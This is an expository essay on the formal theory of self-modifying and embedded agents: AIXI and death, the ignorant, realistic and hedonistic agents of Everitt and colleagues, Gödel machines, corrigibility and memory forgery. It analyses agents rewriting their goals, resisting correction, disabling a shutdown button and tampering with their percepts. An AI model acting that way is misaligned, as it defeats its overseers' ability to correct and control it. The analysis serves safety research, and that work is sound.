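In the paper with the perilous environment, Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability measures death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match the agent's real chance of dying. A program that loops forever may just be a predictor that has stopped producing predictions. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of distributing that probability over possible futures and, in the version they develop, assumes the worst.

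If the lowest possible reward is 0, pessimism gives the same values as the death interpretation. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so the pessimistic agent expects to receive at least 1 in every cycle after the apparent end. This raises the value of the risky policy from 2/3 to 4/3, and the agent prefers it to the safe one. If the end is real, the agent is repeating the anvil mistake. However, subtracting 3 from every reward no longer affects the ranking, so the shift does not make the agent seek death.

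Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. They also mention the option of normalising the probabilities, as one version of joint AIXI does, but this would remove the missing probability and any warning it gave. On all of these interpretations, the agent values a policy as if the policy will stay in force for as long as percepts keep coming. Better estimates of the missing probability would not correct this.

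### Destroyed, damaged and upgraded processors

An anvil can break all of a machine's parts or only one, so modification comes in degrees. Suppose the ray makes the robot press the wrong button with probability $d$ on each of its nine remaining presses. Going without the shield is worth $10-9d$, so the robot should buy the shield if $d$ is greater than 1/9. An agent that can foresee only the end of its percepts would treat $d = 0.01$ and $d = 0.99$ alike, because its percepts continue in both cases.

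Modifications can also improve an agent. If rewards are never negative, missing probability can only lower an option's value, so even an accurate estimate of the chance of death could not represent the benefit of a faster processor. An agent that cannot foresee modifications misses these gains and also fails to protect itself.

| Processor | Percepts afterwards | Later choices | Can the agent learn from it? | Cost of not foreseeing it |
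|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | Stop | None | No | Takes fatal risks |
| Damaged | Continue | Usually worse | Yes, if its records survive | Pays too little for protection |
| Upgraded | Continue | Usually better | Yes | Passes up gains |

The distinction between the first two rows is not always clear. If the processor is ruined but the camera still works, the processor keeps receiving images it can't use. One theorist might call this the end of the agent's percepts and another might call it severe damage, but the robot gets the same reward either way.

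In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, itaibn0 described an agent that runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. Whenever a machine is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act in that place, but it survives to learn from the loss. After a few such losses, it could reasonably predict what losing every machine would be like. However, itaibn0 allowed that the agent might still behave irrationally about cutting its own communication cables. Its experience with destroyed machines would not prepare it for this, because cutting the cables would leave all the cameras and motors working but split the agent into several, each choosing actions based on its own percepts.

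### One problem or two

The anonymous specialist who defended AIXI against Bensinger argues that death, as an end to observations, is no different from receiving the observation "black" forever with some fixed reward, and that AIXI already considers every computable possibility of this kind. Any learner, including a human, may drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is a bad idea. The death-state theorem supports the specialist on values, provided the fixed reward is 0, but it doesn't show that AIXI would give the right hypothesis enough weight in time.

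If death is only a constant percept, it is a fact about the environment, and failing to foresee it has nothing to do with how the agent models its own code. Another of Bensinger's critics made a similar objection, accusing him of conflating the problem of learning in a world where mistakes can be permanent with the problem of planning when actions can change the planner.

According to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed it with him, Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice. The commenter explains that an agent can watch itself act, as a person who is writing sees their own hand holding the pen, so it will form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. This answers the worry about anvils fairly well, but it answers the worry about modification much less well, because the part the agent may fail to model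 is the part that chooses its actions.

Bensinger treats death as one case of a general failure. Near the end of *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob tells Xia not to fixate on the anvil. He wants an agent that can reason about changes to its architecture, and he thinks this ability should cover death without a special equation. Ring and Orseau had already built a model that works this way. Their formula uses whatever program the environment returns, so it needs no separate term for a deleted program. A theory that represents the agent's code can therefore treat death as an extreme modification, but a theory of death does not cover modification in general.

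Engineers could settle the question for any particular agent by exposing it only to damage that they can reverse, then leaving it alone with an anvil. If it kept away, it would have treated death as a severe form of damage, without needing a separate lesson about death. Wyeth expects his hardened AIXI to do this. Rob gives a reason for doubt by comparing AIXI to people who believe that injuring the brain impairs the mind but destroying the brain frees it. Any number of observations of mild damage would be consistent with both that belief and the belief that death is severe damage, so the result would depend on which one the agent's prior favours.

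In the opposite experiment, engineers would teach the agent that its percepts can end, then offer it a shield against a ray that leaves it running but makes it choose badly. An AIXI that had learned only this lesson would refuse the shield. An AIXI that came to understand death could still be mistaken about who will make its later choices. Bensinger therefore concedes too much in the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, where he wrote that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death and eventually arrived at one.

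## How the mistake distorts choices about damage, upgrades and changed goals

An agent that is wrong about who will make its later choices also misjudges the value of anything that would change those choices. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues worked out what such an agent does when it can damage or rewrite itself, and compared it with two agents that make different assumptions.

### Actions that also select the next policy

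In their model, every action has two parts. One part acts on the world, for example by moving a chess piece. The other selects the policy that will choose the next action:

$$a_t=(\breve{a}_t,\ \pi_{t+1})$$

The agent stays the same as long as it selects its present policy. If it selects a different one, that policy chooses the next action and may select another policy. In one of the paper's examples, a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, which counts as selecting a worse policy.

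Ordinary learning doesn't count as a change of policy. A chess program that improves with practice may be following one rule throughout, because a policy responds to the whole history and the program's history keeps growing. (For technical reasons, the agent can select only policies that have names, such as computer programs. If it could select any policy at all, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself.)

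In a second version of the model, the action selects the agent's next utility function, which scores each history between 0 and 1, and the agent then does whatever is best by that score. This version is almost equivalent to the first. For any policy, some utility function gives 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes, so any change of policy can be expressed as a change of goal.

Both versions let the agent make any change at any step. Real machines have far fewer opportunities to do this, but Everitt and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent with unlimited opportunities could still not want to misuse them.

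### Ignorant, realistic and hedonistic agents

To value an action, the agent needs a goal by which to judge later results and a policy that it expects to produce them. Let $u$ be its present utility function and $\pi$ the policy it is evaluating, and let $u'$ and $\pi'$ be the ones that action $a$ selects. Everitt and colleagues define three ways to value the action after a history $h$:

$$\begin{aligned}
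Q^{\pi}_{\text{ignorant}}(ha)&=\mathbb{E}_e\bigl[u(hae)+\gamma\,V^{\pi}_{\text{ignorant}}(hae)\bigr]\\
Q_{\text{realistic}}(ha)&=\mathbb{E}_e\bigl[u(hae)+\gamma\,V^{\pi'}_{\text{realistic}}(hae)\bigr]\\
Q^{\pi}_{\text{hedonistic}}(ha)&=\mathbb{E}_e\bigl[u'(hae)+\gamma\,V^{\pi}_{\text{hedonistic}}(hae)\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_e$ averages over the next percept $e$, and $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the value of the action that $\pi$ picks after $h$.

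An ignorant agent values its options as if its current policy will choose all its later actions, whatever happens to it in the meantime. A realistic agent predicts its later actions from the policy it will have when it takes them. Both judge the results by their current goal, while a hedonistic agent judges each later step by the goal it will have at that step.

Designers who adopt the Cartesian model typically build ignorant agents, because the model assumes that actions can never affect the agent, so the agent's calculations leave out $\pi'$. AIXI's formula is the ignorant value function with the best possible policy substituted for $\pi$. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent whose world model represents self-modification could still optimise the ignorant function. Joint AIXI, which ignores its own predictions when it plans, comes close to this.

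### Damage and overclocking

Everitt and colleagues prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. They compare two policies that always take the same actions in the world but select different successors at one step, and show that both have the same ignorant value. The agent therefore rates an excellent successor and a ruined circuit board equally, and may select either.

In the model, the agent can combine any act in the world with any successor. Outside the model, choosing an act often means choosing a particular successor too, so the ignorant agent has a definite preference, but for the wrong reasons. The following numbers are invented and do not come from the paper. Suppose a robot discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step and its present policy yields a reward of 0.5 per step, so continuing with that policy is worth $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$. It can take a shortcut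 through a furnace room, which yields 0.8 now but damages its processor so that its later choices yield only 0.1 per step. Or it can overclock the processor, which yields 0.2 now and 0.9 per step afterwards.

| Act | Ignorant forecast | True value | Ignorant agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 5 | 5 | |
| Take the shortcut | 0.8 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.3 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 | Accepts |
| Overclock | 0.2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3 | Declines |

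Each wrong choice leaves the robot 3.3 worse off than the right one would. The ignorant forecast depends only on the immediate payment, so the robot accepts any modification with a payment above 0.5 and declines any with a payment below it, however good or bad the consequences.

The realistic agent uses the true values, but it will still let its processor be modified if the rewards are large enough. With a reward of $r_0$ now and $r_1$ per step afterwards, it accepts a modification if $r_0+9r_1$ is greater than 5. If the shortcut gave a reward of 1 and left the robot receiving 0.45 per step, it would be worth 5.05, and the realistic agent would take it.

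### Who gains from an upgrade

The overclocked robot earns more because it makes better choices, so its earlier choices were not the best available. A perfect optimiser would gain nothing from overclocking. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent always has an optimal policy that never modifies itself. In their model, a modification affects the world only by changing the agent's later actions, and an optimal policy already chooses the best ones. Their theorems therefore apply better to the furnace room than to overclocking, which matters only to an agent with limited computation.

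An agent about to get a faster processor faces a difficulty of its own, which Hibbard describes in his work on self-modelling agents. A slow machine cannot work out in time what it would choose if it were faster, because the world keeps changing while it simulates the faster machine. The agent therefore cannot have the kind of correct foresight found in the realistic formula, even if it knows exactly which processor it will get.

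In Hibbard's solution, the agent predicts how well it will do instead of what it will do. It calculates the discounted utility that followed each action in its history, treats these values as further observations, and learns a model that predicts them. It then takes the action with the highest predicted value. If the robot had a record of ten steps, starting with the one in which it overclocked its processor, it would value the overclocking at about 7.9. The estimate would approach 8.3 as the record grew. The robot would not need to know which moves the faster processor would pick.

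Hibbard illustrates this with chess, where a program's rating rises with the number of moves it looks ahead, regularly enough to predict an improved program's strength before anyone builds it. He also expects his agent to learn from upgrades to other machines, because it prefers short models and one explanation for all the upgrades would be shorter than separate ones. However, the agent has to extrapolate from past changes, so it could badly misjudge an upgrade unlike any on record.

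### Rewriting the goal

Everitt and colleagues describe a generally intelligent program that plays chess by submitting moves through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Its designers expect it to use its intelligence to find good moves, but a bug in the interface lets the program submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

A hedonistic agent submits the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that always selecting this utility function is optimal for such an agent, because doing so achieves a hedonistic value of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest any policy can have. Afterwards the agent has no reason to win at chess, though it may have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old goal. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off, and the paper leaves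 open when to expect each outcome.

Better predictions would not help the hedonistic agent, because it judges later actions by the wrong goal. The result holds even if the formula correctly uses $\pi'$ for those actions. An agent can therefore make two separate mistakes, one about which policy will choose later actions and one about which goal to judge them by. A Cartesian agent typically makes only the first mistake.

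The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone because it foresees that a version of itself that was satisfied with any move would win fewer games, which is worse by its present goal. More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later selects will also act optimally by the original goal. If the agent selected a successor that would choose badly after some percept, its expected utility would be lower than if it kept its present policy, because the model gives every percept a positive probability. An optimal policy would therefore not select that successor, and the same argument applies at each later step.

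The agent may still change itself, for example into a faster program that behaves the same way, but such changes are harmless. Its designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, and such a penalty might also rule out useful changes.

The guarantee has two gaps that matter for a physical machine. It covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce, so a successor may behave terribly on off-policy histories, such as those that follow a flipped bit. The theorem also protects the utility function but not the percepts it takes as input. If the chess player's utility is its latest reward, a realistic version might tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere possibility of such tampering gives an agent a strong motive to preserve itself, much as a rewritten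 goal does for the hedonistic agent.

### What the agent already has to know

In the model, the agent knows which policy each of its actions selects. The robot outside the furnace room must already know that the heat will leave it with a policy that earns 0.1 per step. Bensinger's complaint was that AIXI could never acquire this kind of knowledge. The theorems don't address that complaint, because they compare agents that have the same information and use it differently. Everitt and colleagues call this a limitation and propose, as a next step, having the agent learn the consequences of its self-modifications.

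They also assume that the agent's beliefs are "modification-independent", meaning that the probability of a percept depends on what the agent has done in the world and not on which policies it has installed. They call this mainly a technical assumption, reasonable as long as the agent's internals have some integrity. The assumption excludes both of Soares's games, where Omega can treat two programs differently even if they make the same moves. In such a world, even a perfect optimiser could have good reason to install a particular program.

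The model also excludes changes that the agent does not make itself, such as a technician patching the code or a cosmic ray hitting the processor. For such cases, Everitt and colleagues refer to Orseau and Ring's model, in which the environment can rewrite the agent. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes formal results on self-modification as conditional on their assumptions about goals, rationality and reasoning about successors.

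### Changing only for a proven improvement

A simpler safeguard would be to let the agent change itself only if the change is a definite improvement. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent with this rule never changes its policy. The proof requires a constant discount rate and an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program. Everitt and colleagues dropped the rule and showed that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

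They also point out that Hibbard's result applies to ignorant agents. An ignorant agent never sees any gain from changing its policy, so the rule keeps it as it is. But the rule works only when nothing else comes with the change. The shortcut through the furnace room comes with a payment of 0.8, which makes it look like a definite improvement, from 5 to 5.3. An agent needs a correct forecast to apply the rule safely. Hibbard noted that the framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation, and thought it would be useful to include it in the agent's world model.

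The Gödel machine does include it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts with a program that has two parts, one that deals with the environment and one that searches for proofs. The search uses axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the utility function, including the cost of computing time. The machine rewrites itself once it has proved that

$$u(\text{switch to the new program now})>u(\text{keep the present program})$$

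If the machine keeps its present program, it also keeps searching for rewrites, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for an even better rewrite. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher. In a relaxed version, the machine also accepts rewrites that it can prove do no harm.

The Gödel machine is a realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense, since it predicts what the new program will do and judges the results by its present utility function. It can replace that function only if it can prove that the new one is better by the old one's standards. Because it counts computing time, it can also account for the benefits of an upgrade. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a 100-year lifetime spends ten years building faster hardware. If the best strategy in its environment is to repeat one simple action as fast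 as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It also doesn't have to calculate exact values, so it could overclock the robot after proving only that doing so is worth more than 5.

A Gödel machine passes up every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that stronger axioms would not fix this. It shows that no automatic check that always finishes can accept all real improvements to a program and nothing else, because a candidate program can run the check on itself, then perform badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. A check based on proofs can avoid accepting bad rewrites, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

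The proofs also depend on the accuracy of the axioms about the hardware. The machine can read parts of its own memory and use what it finds in a proof, but its designers supply the rules for how the hardware changes from one step to the next. If the designers left out heat, the machine could prove that a policy of taking the shortcut was an improvement. Schmidhuber acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors and suggests using probabilistic axioms. These would help only with the errors they described, so the Gödel machine, like the agent in Everitt and colleagues' model, begins with the knowledge in dispute.

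### Resisting correction

A realistic agent wants its later versions to keep its present goal even if its designers got that goal wrong. Suppose the designers intend to correct the robot's goal after the current step, and the corrected robot would earn only 0.1 per step by its present goal. The robot then values its future at $0.5+0.9\times 1=1.4$ instead of 5, so it would give up as much as 3.6 to prevent the correction, the same amount it would give up to prevent damage that reduced its later earnings to 0.1 per step.

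The ignorant robot expects 5 whether or not the designers correct it, so it would give up nothing to stop them. This is a benefit of the Cartesian mistake, and at least one safety proposal may depend on it. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, notes that a well-known design for agents that accept interruption works only if the model's states leave out the agent and the shutdown signals.

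In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), announcing the work, reported that no proposal had yet met all the requirements. Everitt and colleagues mention two related problems. If an agent's utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people want, a realistic agent will prefer to become a version that has stopped learning. It may also remove a routine that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

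Hudson's proposal keeps the agent's foresight and changes its goals. In a small grid world, an agent has to reach a target, and the direct route crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables the requests. Suppose that going directly and refusing any request is worth 5, pressing the button first is worth 4.5, and going directly but accepting requests is worth 3. The agent will go directly and refuse any request. If its designers forbid refusal, it will press the button first. If they reward it for accepting requests, it may cross the tile repeatedly to collect the reward.

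The transformed goal pays the agent, for each action, what that action would have been worth if the agent had refused all updates, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting them:

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot[i=1]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $G$ is the original goal, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the same action with updates refused and accepted, respectively. Going directly and accepting requests is now worth $5+\delta$, more than any alternative. The agent also cares only about this immediate reward, so it is indifferent to which goal its later versions pursue. It receives the reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out, which removes the incentive to alter its own goal or beliefs on purpose.

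Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and leads to the same actions apart from accepting updates, provided that the original goal attaches no value to the agent's having a particular goal. However, the agent has no reason to avoid blocking an update by accident or by a method that has no drawback for it, so the designers must make sure that every way of blocking updates has some drawback. They must also instil the new goal before the agent learns only the original one, because an agent with only the original goal would still resist the change.

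### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues' guarantee assumes a perfect optimiser, and it would be natural to expect a nearly perfect one to do nearly as well. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this is wrong. They use the same model, but allow the agent to fall short of the best achievable value by up to $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the policy in force at step $t$ falls short by about

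$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With a discount of 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have earned. It grows because the agent discounts later losses. A loss of 1 at step 45 counts for less than 0.01 at the first step, so an agent whose choices are accurate only to within 0.01 may select a successor that will incur it. A more impatient agent, with a discount of 0.5, could lose everything by the ninth step.

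Errors in the agent's knowledge do not grow in this way. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step and it optimises perfectly, it loses at most 0.2 at a discount of 0.9, however long it runs. Small errors in its beliefs about the environment or in its discount rate also cause bounded losses. An agent that optimises perfectly always chooses what is best according to its slightly mistaken views, so it never selects a successor that looks worse to it.

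These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate so badly. Their comparison also depends on assuming that agents that cannot modify themselves stay within $\varepsilon$ of the best value after every history. For a self-modifying agent, the limit applies only at the start, because its successors make the later decisions. Engineers could avoid the problem by finding a way to hold every successor to the same limit. Human correction would be another remedy, but Tětek and colleagues leave it out of their model, and a realistic agent would have a reason to resist it.

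An agent that knew about its own errors might be more reluctant to modify itself, but those errors would also affect its reasoning about them.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a different loss, the loss of the ability to learn. Their agent can change its learning rule, the hypotheses it can express, its architecture, its substrate, or its method of approving changes. It makes any change that it can prove raises its immediate utility, which it calculates from limited evidence.

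In Wang and colleagues' main example, the agent sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and it can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this seems to help. Each increase may fit the existing data a little better. But with 20 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can reproduce any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify the next example correctly. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of being able to learn if and only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of all the hypotheses it could come to use. They propose approving a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps complexity below a limit that depends on the amount of data.

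They find that moving the agent to a different substrate preserves what it can learn, though not necessarily the speed, if the new machine is also a general-purpose computer. Moving it to a strictly weaker machine with finite memory may not. Their proofs assume that the examples come independently from a fixed source, so they don't cover an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same concern to human oversight, arguing that an agent can edit itself in ways that preserve its current performance but make later corrections less effective.

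Moser and colleagues show that a series of changes can do harm even if each one passes a reliable test. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each revision makes the program fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another. After five revisions, its score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would expose the loss. A realistic agent that used the test score as its estimate of future success would have made all five revisions, even though it correctly predicted what each new version would do within the time limit.

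## When the change is made to the agent's memory

An intruder can change what a robot does without altering its program. If someone replaces the stored history $h$ with a false one, $h'$, the same policy $\pi$ returns $\pi(h')$ instead of $\pi(h)$. A realistic agent correctly predicts the policy it will have later, but it would still be wrong about its later actions unless it also predicted what its memory would contain.

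An edit to memory can also remove the evidence of the edit. If heat damages a robot's processor, the robot's records may still show that its choices got worse afterwards, but a robot whose records were edited has only those records to check for signs of the change.

In their 2012 paper on memory, Orseau and Ring assume that the environment can rewrite the agent's memory but not its code. The edit may be an accident, such as amnesia after a car crash, or another agent may make it on purpose. They ask whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could tell that its memory had been changed.

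### A world that writes the whole record

For AIXI, memory is simply the true history. Orseau and Ring instead let the environment output an entire history at every step, which becomes the agent's next memory:

$$m_{t+1}=o_t$$

Here $m_t$ is the agent's memory at step $t$ and $o_t$ is the environment's output. An honest environment outputs the old record plus the latest action and observation, while a dishonest one may shorten the record or replace it completely. The agent treats whatever record it receives as accurate and takes the action its policy gives for that record.

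Orseau and Ring call a record true if it has one entry for each step so far and has only ever grown by adding entries at the end, and counterfeit otherwise. Their first theorem is that an agent can prove some records counterfeit. It uses the recorded observations to recalculate what it would have done at each step, then compares the results with the recorded actions. If any action differs, the record is counterfeit.

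Suppose a robot presses button 1 first, repeats a button that gives a reward, and switches when it gets none. A careless forger writes "pressed 1, rewarded; pressed 2, rewarded" into its memory. The robot can tell that this is false, because it would have pressed 1 again after the first reward. If a forger who knows the policy writes "pressed 1, rewarded; pressed 1, rewarded," the robot finds nothing wrong. The check exposes a false observation only if the observation would have changed what the robot did, so a robot that always pressed 1 could never detect one.

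Someone could disable a robot that uses the reality check of Alexander and colleagues by writing one wrong action into its record, because the robot would then repeat one fixed action. Alexander and colleagues also built test environments about false memories, including one that rewards an agent for acting as it would if extra turns had come before its real history. The agent's record stays intact, so to do well on purpose the agent has to work out how a false memory would change its choices.

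### Cutting the record and growing it again

Orseau and Ring's second theorem shows that the environment can forge a long record of complicated behavior by getting the right actions from the agent itself. A forger who instead guessed at random between two buttons would get twenty presses right about once in a million attempts.

Suppose the environment adds ten entries to the record over ten steps without altering any. It then deletes the last five and changes the last remaining observation. The robot chose all the remaining actions before it saw that observation, so they still match its policy. The robot continues from the altered record, and the environment repeats the procedure. After 1,000 steps, the environment has edited the record about 100 times. The record has about 500 entries, and all of them pass the check. This works against any deterministic policy, however intelligent.

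In each round, the environment receives the robot's responses to two versions of the same observation, but the robot remembers only the second. Orseau and Ring conclude that the environment may gain more information about the agent than the agent can detect. An interrogator with this power could ask a question, note the answer, erase the exchange and try a different wording.

### Agents with a reliable watch

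A tamper-proof watch would reveal this trick, since it would show 1,000 steps when the record had only 500 entries. Orseau and Ring therefore consider forged records of the right length, which are harder to make because the environment has to insert actions that the agent never took. They offer three "statements" about this case, with supporting arguments, but don't call them theorems because full proofs would need additional formalism.

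The first statement is about a prediction-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever it predicts the next observation correctly. One world always shows it a 0, and another always shows it a 1. In both, the agent makes only a limited number of wrong predictions, and after that a program could reproduce its behavior. If it has reached this point in both worlds by step 1,000, the environment can then switch the agent's memory between its records of the two worlds at every step, forever. The agent remembers only 0s, then only 1s, then only 0s again, and every action in both records is one it would have taken.

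Such an environment would need to contain the agent's first thousand actions in both worlds. It can, because any finite list can be part of a program, even if no program could have calculated it. The argument therefore shows that the deceiving environment exists, but not that an intruder could find it. An intruder could get the list more easily for an ordinary robot with a deterministic program, by copying the program, feeding the copy false observations and recording what it does.

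The second statement extends the argument to reward-seeking agents such as AIXI, which stop exploring in some environments and settle into a routine. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, describe a variant of AIXI that never stops exploring, but it must explore less and less often or it would lose too much reward. Orseau and Ring reply that such an agent still follows a computable strategy most of the time, and that their argument holds if the environment can predict when it does.

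They also consider an agent that encrypts its record. At best, this would work only in an environment that lets the agent write to its own memory, and the world that always shows 0 doesn't let it do so. Orseau later said in the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013) that hiding a memory's contents can only delay an attacker.

According to the third statement, a knowledge-seeking agent is different. Orseau (2011) designed this agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* to explore its world as well as possible, and proved that it eventually does so under certain ways of weighting the future. If a program could always predict the agent's next action, there would be two worlds that respond identically to the predicted actions but differently to the others, and the agent would never find out which one it was in. This contradicts Orseau's result, so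 no program can keep predicting the agent. Orseau and Ring conclude that an environment could make only finitely many edits without being detected.

They admit a gap in this argument. The environment might not need to predict anything if it could turn a genuine record into a different consistent one, for example by swapping all the 0s and 1s. That swap fails because the agent's first action is always the same, but they haven't ruled out others. The agent also needs the watch, since cutting and regrowing the record works on it too. Most importantly for real machines, the argument relies on the agent being uncomputable, because a deterministic knowledge-seeking program that ran on a computer would be as easy to copy as any other.

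Orseau also told Muehlhauser that knowledge, unlike reward, cannot be faked, because the agent already knows whatever it might plant for itself to find. This reasoning assumes that the agent's memory is intact. If someone deletes a fact from it, the agent will count that fact as new when it encounters it again. The 2011 agent could also mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013) corrected this flaw, but Orseau and Ring's argument about memory concerns the older agent.

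### A world that pays only random agents

Orseau and Ring do prove the third theorem, which describes a single environment where every deterministic agent receives no reward and an agent that acts at random receives a positive average reward. In the two-button version, the environment gives no reward for the first two steps and leaves the agent with the same memory, called "blank" here, after each. It records which button the agent presses at the second step. From the third step on, it gives a reward of 1 for the other button and 0 for the recorded one. After every unrewarded press, it resets the agent's memory to blank.

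Suppose a deterministic agent presses left at the second step. At the third step its memory is blank again, so it presses left again and earns nothing, and this repeats forever. Its average reward is 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step presses the other button half the time, so its average approaches 1/2. (Orseau and Ring give the average for $n$ actions as $1/n$, but their construction actually yields $1-1/n$, because only one action goes unpaid. The two agree when $n$ is 2.)

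An agent that knew the rules could do better than the coin. After a rewarded press, its memory contains a reward, so it can tell this state from the blank one. Suppose it presses left with probability 0.9 when its memory is blank and always presses right when it remembers a reward. The environment will usually have recorded left. If so, the agent sooner or later presses right by chance, and from then on it keeps pressing right and receives a reward of 1 at every step. Averaged over both possible records, its reward is about 0.95 per step. The agent needs chance only to get out of the blank state. A reliable watch could replace chance, since the agent could press left for two steps and right from then on.

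Every deterministic policy, even an uncomputable one, fails in Orseau and Ring's environment. No ordinary Cartesian environment has this property. For any computable deterministic policy, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from that policy, but another deterministic policy would do perfectly well in it.

Earlier work on agents without a full memory had found the same advantage. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan give an example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* in which the agent cannot distinguish between two states. In each state, one button gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other button gives $-R$ and leaves it where it is. The buttons swap effects between the two states. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that always presses the same button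 gets a total of at best $-8R$. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected total of 0. Alternating between the buttons gives at least $8R$, but the agent must remember which button it pressed last.

The agent in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) is an absent-minded driver. She gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, which leads home, and 1 for driving past both. The exits look alike, and she cannot remember whether she has already passed one. If she always exits she gets 0, and if she never does she gets 1. Tossing a coin at each exit gives her 1.25 on average, and exiting with probability 1/3 gives her 4/3, the best she can do. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomizing at each decision can beat every fixed plan only if the decision maker may face the same decision twice without knowing it. An environment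 that resets an agent's memory puts the agent in this position.

Random choices, however, weaken the check for forgeries. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin is equally likely to produce any sequence of a given length, so its recorded actions can't reveal a forgery. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could verify its history. A biased policy provides some evidence. If an agent presses left with probability 0.9 each time, it would press right ten times in a row in only about one in ten billion runs of ten presses, so a record of ten right presses would be strong evidence of forgery.

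Some current AI agents are in a similar position. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built on a large language model, that saves its progress and a list of "verified facts" and then clears the rest of its conversation. If someone altered one of these facts, the agent could check it against the conversation until the conversation was cleared. After that, it would have only its instructions, the question and the saved notes. Redoing its earlier reasoning would not reliably reveal the edit, because the agent's outputs in the paper's tests are partly random.

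### An agent that allows for false memories

Orseau and Ring also sketch a modification-aware agent, which knows that the environment writes its memory. The agent therefore can't be sure of its own past actions, or even of how many steps it has taken. It has only its present memory state $m$, and its policy gives a probability for each action in each memory state. To act well, it has to judge which environments are likely to have produced $m$.

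This leads to an infinite regress. To choose an action now, the agent has to predict what it will choose at the next step. But at that step it won't remember the present one, so it will have to consider every state it might have come from and what it would have done there. Its view of the future and its view of the past depend on each other. AIXI avoids the problem because it takes its past as known.

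Orseau and Ring break the regress by treating all past action sequences of the same length as equally likely. They then assign the memory state the weight

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\sum_t\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{N_{q,t}(m)}{|A|^t}$$

where $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, and $N_{q,t}(m)$ is the number of action sequences of length $t$ after which $q$ leaves the agent with memory $m$. Dividing by $|A|^t$, the number of all such sequences, turns this into a proportion. The agent doesn't know the time, so it sums over all possible times. The weights $\gamma_t/\Gamma$ add up to 1 and favor early steps.

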